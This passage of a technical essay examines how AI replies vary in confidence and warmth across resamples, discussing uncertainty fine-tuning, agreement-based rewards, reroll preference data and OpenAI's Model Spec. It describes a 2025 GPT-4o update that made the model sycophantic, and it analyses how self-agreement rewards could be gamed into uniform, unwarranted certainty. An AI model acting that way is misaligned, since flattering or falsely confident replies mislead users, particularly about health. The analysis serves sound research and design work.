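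A careless training target could easily remove useful variation in decisiveness between easy and hard questions. Suppose a model's average decisiveness is 0.95 on easy questions and 0.55 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the standard deviation among replies that make the same claim is 0.1. The variance between questions is then 0.04, and the variance from expressive spread is 0.01. Penalising the total variance would mostly penalise the differences between questions, which are worth keeping.

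That leaves expressive spread as the only clear candidate for narrowing. When replies to the same question make the same claim, a reader usually learns nothing from differences in how confident they sound. The main exception is when the model's reasoning differs between samples, since a reply based on a better argument may deserve to sound more confident.

### Lower temperature and instructions on voice

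Lowering the temperature takes no training, but it narrows expressive and factual spread together. Suppose one token determines the advice about the mole, with a 60% chance of leading to "harmless" and a 40% chance of "see a doctor". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "harmless" rises to 69%, and at 0.25 it rises to 84%. Anyone who resampled at a lower temperature to estimate the model's confidence would get a higher number, even though the model has no more information about the mole.

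The same change makes the most likely opener, such as "Yes" in the first-word example, even more likely. If replies that open with "Yes" are overconfident, more people will get an overconfident reply.

Instructions can target the voice more directly, though they have had little effect on confidence. When Eikema and colleagues asked three small open models to express uncertainty, scores on cMFG, a faithfulness measure on which a model that never hedges gets 0.5, rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.55–0.59.

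A stricter instruction, such as "use 'probably' in every medical recommendation", would narrow the spread in the mole replies. It would also add "probably" to advice about crushing chest pain, which should sound more urgent.

Instructions are better suited to warmth, because there is no intrinsic level of warmth for a reply to match. An instruction such as "Acknowledge the person's worry in one sentence, then give the advice" would rule out the coldest and most gushing replies about the mole. The developer should still check accuracy afterwards, since Ibrahim and colleagues saw signs of extra errors when they merely told a model to be warmer.

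### Fine-tuning on faithfully hedged replies

Eikema and colleagues introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which teaches a model to match its hedging to how consistent its answers are across repeated samples. The method requires only the model and a set of questions, without correct answers. The researchers built the training data in five steps.

1. Draw ten replies to a question from the original model, without lowering the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens.
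2. Split each reply into its claims. (They skipped this step for their trivia questions, because at least 98% of the replies made a single claim.)
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of the other nine replies that don't contradict it.
4. Look up a hedge for that confidence. "Likely" covers values above 0.55 and up to 0.70, for example, and "certain" covers those above 0.90.
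5. Have another language model work the hedge into the claim, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely."

They then fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten replies. They kept all ten replies to each question, including the minority answers, so the training data preserved the original mix of answers and changed only how sure each one sounded.

With 5,654 questions, generating the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single H100 chip. Working the hedges into the sentence produced cMFG scores of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three models. Adding them as a separate sentence was less effective, with scores from 0.59 to 0.73. For OLMo2 13B, the gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy across all three sets fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

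For each of the six "harmless" replies about the mole, the method would find that five of the other nine replies agree, which gives a confidence of 0.56 and the hedge "likely". All six would get that hedge, so the training examples would have no expressive spread. For each "doctor" reply, three of the other nine agree, which gives a confidence of 0.33 and the hedge "somewhat doubtful". The model would learn to write, "It is somewhat doubtful that you should see a doctor this week."

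That sentence accurately reflects the model's samples, but it could endanger the reader. A model that is unsure of a film director's name should say so, but it may have good reason to send someone to a doctor even when it has low confidence that they need one. When giving advice, the model should therefore hedge the facts ("this is probably harmless") and keep the recommendation firm ("but have it checked, because it has changed shape"). A developer would have to decide what the model should recommend before using this method, with help from doctors.

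Some expressive spread can survive this training, as the Woody Allen replies showed. One likely reason is that ten samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. If a model's true confidence in a claim is 0.6, the other nine replies produce the label "likely" only about half the time, and a stronger or weaker hedge otherwise. A model trained on many such questions may learn to vary its hedges in the same way. With 100 samples per question, the label would be "likely" about 82% of the time, but sampling would take ten times as much compute.

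A model's confidence can stay steady while its wording varies. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version on two sets of hedges, switching between them at random, so that "likely" in one example might be "reasonably possible" in another. It scored 0.80, slightly above the version with a single set. The sampling method also made little difference after training, as the single-set version scored 0.76 with ordinary sampling and 0.78 when it always took the most likely token.

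The tuned OLMo2 13B was less faithful than the original on 94 of 932 test questions. Faithfulness dropped most where the model was very consistent but the tuned version hedged anyway. This error is a risk in urgent advice, where a needless "very likely" could weaken a warning. The method also can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Eikema and colleagues tested it only on short factual answers.

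### Rewarding agreement between samples

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write replies to a prompt, scores them, and updates the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score could reward a reply for agreeing with the model's other replies to the same prompt. Yona and colleagues cite three 2025 studies as successful uses of rewards based on a model's own internal signals. An agreement reward's effect on voice depends on what the replies must agree on.

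Suppose the reward is the share of other samples that give the same advice. A "harmless" reply about the mole earns 0.56 and a "doctor" reply earns 0.33. Training makes "harmless" more common, which raises its reward, and unless something else prevents it, the model ends up saying "harmless" every time. Its intrinsic confidence is then 1, so sounding certain would be faithful by the usual definition.

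Rewarding replies for matching the confidence of others that make the same claim would not change the advice itself. It would pull the "harmless" replies together around 0.6. The "doctor" replies would settle around 0.7, which is still too high for advice that appears four times in ten. Replies would earn the full reward at any shared confidence level, so a second reward could push that level up without reducing the first. If human raters prefer firm answers, the model could become certain about everything while its confidence stayed the same from sample to sample. GPT-5.4's uncertainty phrases never varied but tracked the forecasts poorly, which shows that consistency does not guarantee accurate confidence.

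A better reward penalises the squared gap between a reply's decisiveness D and the model's intrinsic confidence C:

reward = −(D − C)²

The average penalty for a claim is the squared bias plus the expressive spread, by the identity used earlier. The model can reduce this penalty to zero only if the confidence it expresses matches its consistency in every sample.

The developer has to calculate C from a frozen copy of the original model. If C is recalculated from the model in training, that model can give the same answer every time, which makes C equal to 1, and state it with certainty. The penalty is then zero whether or not the answer is right. Even with a frozen copy, the developer should check that the mix of answers hasn't shifted. The reward also has the same problem with "somewhat doubtful" advice, so it suits factual claims better than recommendations.

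### What disagreement between samples is worth

Disagreement between samples is worth keeping because it helps detect errors. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 kinds of question. They compared the confidence a model stated, from 0 to 100, with the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They also tried the plain average of the two.

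The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. A score that ranked answers at random would get 50%.

| Questions | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, two samples | Agreement, two samples | Both, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3% | 73.4% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Health | 69.9% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Law | 57.4% | 58.5% | 61.4% | 65.4% |

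Agreement between two samples is a crude signal, but it adds information beyond stated confidence. Suppose two replies about the mole each state 90%. The combined score is 0.95 if they agree and 0.70 if they disagree, in which case the product can warn the user or look for more evidence.

If training made the samples agree on every question, agreement would be 100% for both right and wrong answers, so the combined score would rank answers just as stated confidence does. On these figures, its performance would fall by about 11 percentage points in mathematics and four in health, assuming stated confidence didn't change.

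The same experiment offers some support for narrowing expressive spread. Averaging stated confidence over eight samples, counting only those that gave the most common answer, raised the score from 71.3% to 81.4% in mathematics and from 69.9% to 74.3% in health. So part of the variation in stated confidence between samples is probably noise. A model trained to state the average in a single response could give a reader some of the benefit of eight samples. Not all of the gain would carry over, because the extra samples also bring in different chains of reasoning and can change which answer is most common.

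*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested older and smaller Qwen2.5 models and found agreement more informative than stated confidence. On 842 questions, agreement among ten samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032). Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low scores.

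Stated confidence still had the smaller calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. A developer who checks only calibration error after training could therefore approve a model that sounds equally unsure about everything.

Some variety is useful. Someone writing a wedding speech may want one tender draft and one dry one, and someone writing to an estranged brother may not know which tone is right until they see it. Training to narrow the spread on medical questions could make these replies more uniform too. Developers can guard against this by including creative and personal prompts in the evaluation and requiring their spread in tone to stay roughly the same as before training.

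### When rerolls become training data

If a developer treats the reply a person keeps after a reroll as the better one, training could make replies more comforting on average. The log records which reply the person kept, but usually not why.

ChatGPT has collected comparisons of this kind. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that in May 2023 its interface asked people who had regenerated a reply whether the new one was better, worse or the same. The paper also notes that OpenAI had used feedback from the interface about false replies, along with other data, to train the reward models used for GPT-4. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and its predictions serve as scores in reinforcement learning.

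A small preference for comfort could have a large effect. Suppose a quarter of people who reroll keep the more comforting of two replies, while the rest choose for reasons that have nothing to do with comfort. The more comforting reply then wins 62.5% of the time. A standard reward model would score it higher by ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. If that were the only reward, the odds of a comforting reply would change as follows:

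new odds = old odds × exp(0.51/β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If 20% of replies are comforting before training, the share rises to 76% when β is 0.2 and to 98% when β is 0.1. Real training mixes many rewards, so the shift would usually be smaller, but it would affect everyone, including people who never regenerate a reply.

At 98%, the replies also vary little in comfort. A developer who monitored only the spread would see this as an improvement. In the mole example, if the replies that call the mole harmless are the more comforting ones, training on comfort also makes that advice more common.

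Something similar happened with a different kind of feedback when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

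OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. It did so although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. A trial that measures user approval is a weak safeguard if that approval is part of what goes wrong.

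OpenAI's account doesn't mention rerolls. *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that training on "reroll-then-keep" would create the same problem. The post overstates its case by saying OpenAI named "this exact dynamic", and it gives no sources for its own figures. Its reasoning is still sound, because a thumbs-up and a kept reply both record what pleased someone at the time.

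The simplest precaution is to leave rerolls out of the preference data. A developer who wants to use them should at least separate complaints about facts or length from the rest, and have a reviewer check both replies for accuracy without knowing which one the person kept. Before release, the developer should compare the average and spread of the new model's comfort and confidence with the previous model's.

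### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, implies that a model's confidence in a claim should be steady but leaves more room for warmth to vary. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the section on honesty, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. An earlier version treated expressing uncertainty more practically, as one way to reduce the impact of mistakes (OpenAI, 2025).

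Newsroom America's summary includes no rule about whether repeated replies should match, but a rule about honesty in each reply still limits the spread across replies. If a model is equally uncertain about a claim in two samples, "certainly" and "possibly" can't both describe that uncertainty truthfully.

OpenAI has become less prescriptive about tone. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version drops most of the detailed style guidance and says models should adapt to what people prefer. That is a reason for tone to differ between people, but not for it to differ at random for one person, who would get a style that suits them only some of the time.

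The Spec also limits how far the model should adapt to users. They can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on this risk, which is that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. Training on whichever reply people keep would seem to conflict with that passage.

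Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat passages on kindness and loving humanity as style guidance and cut them back. He contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. I think his criticism matters for warmth in particular, because a cold reply about the mole is as acceptable as a kind one if care for the reader is only a style. If care is part of how the model should treat people, the coldest replies are failures, and a developer has a reason to train them away without making the other replies more effusive.

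OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so none of this shows how current models behave.

### Remedies outside training

Some of the harm from spread comes from users seeing one reply without knowing what the others would have been. A product can address that without changing the model.

Showing several replies at once reveals disagreement. With three independent replies to the mole question, the person has a 72% chance of seeing both "harmless" and "see a doctor". With five, the chance is 91%. This suits creative work, where people want to choose, and factual questions, where they can check for agreement. Several replies take longer to read, though, and someone looking for comfort can pick the most comforting one. In the small user study by Swoopes and colleagues, showing ten replies did not clearly change trust.

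The product could instead draw the extra replies in the background and show one, with a note if the others disagree. Two draws would miss the disagreement about the mole roughly half the time, so important advice needs more than two. Each draw takes more compute, which is a good reason to limit this to medical, legal and financial questions.

Keeping earlier replies visible takes little effort and is useful in most cases. When a new reply replaces the old one, the person may take it as a correction. According to tianpan.co, the model draws both replies from the same distribution, so there is usually no reason to expect the later one to be better. Showing numbered replies side by side makes this easier to see, and makes it harder to forget the two earlier replies that recommended a doctor when the latest one doesn't.

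A product can also ask users what should change before generating another reply, so that they make a specific request instead of resampling blindly. The blog post suggests short options such as "too long", "factually off" and "just curious". An option such as "I'm still worried" could also help, because people could say so instead of resampling in search of a gentler reply. The question should be optional, since requiring an answer would annoy people who only want a shorter reply.

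The post goes further and recommends a soft limit, with a compulsory question at the third reroll and help with rewriting the prompt at the fourth. It says rerolls fell by 40% to 60% for teams using this approach, but it doesn't name the teams. Even if the figure is right, fewer rerolls wouldn't show that people were better off, because a worried person might ask another chatbot instead.

Repeated requests for reassurance need a different response, and the model often can't provide it alone because a reroll button that resends the same input doesn't show that the person has asked before. The product has to count the requests and include the count in the prompt. By the third request about the same mole, the reply could ask whether anything has changed. If nothing has, it could repeat the advice with the same confidence and no extra comfort, say what changes in the mole would alter that advice,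 and offer help with booking an appointment.

This approach needs testing with patients and clinicians before wide use. It may seem patronising to people comparing answers for accuracy and cold to people in distress. The case of Ashton, the teenager who feared skin cancer, also suggests that it won't stop the checking by itself.

### Choosing by type of use

A general chatbot uses one model for all of these purposes, so its training has to depend on the kind of prompt. The table gives a starting point for each kind.

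| Use | Confidence in a given claim | Warmth | Differences in the answer | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Narrow it around intrinsic confidence | Low priority | Keep them detectable | Fine-tune on faithful hedges |
| Medical and other urgent advice | Correct the average, then narrow | Remove dismissive and falsely soothing replies | Correct the advice against expert judgement | Test the advice before training the voice |
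| Emotional support | Narrow it for factual claims | Set a minimum and adapt to the person | Allow different suggestions if all are safe | Give an instruction on voice and check accuracy |
| Contested moral questions | Narrow it for factual claims | Keep it similar whatever the verdict | Keep the range of defensible views | Set out the main views in one reply |
| Creative writing | Leave it | Leave it | Leave them | Show several drafts |
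| Repeated requests for reassurance | Hold it steady across requests | Hold it steady across requests | Change the answer only for new information | Have the product track repeats |
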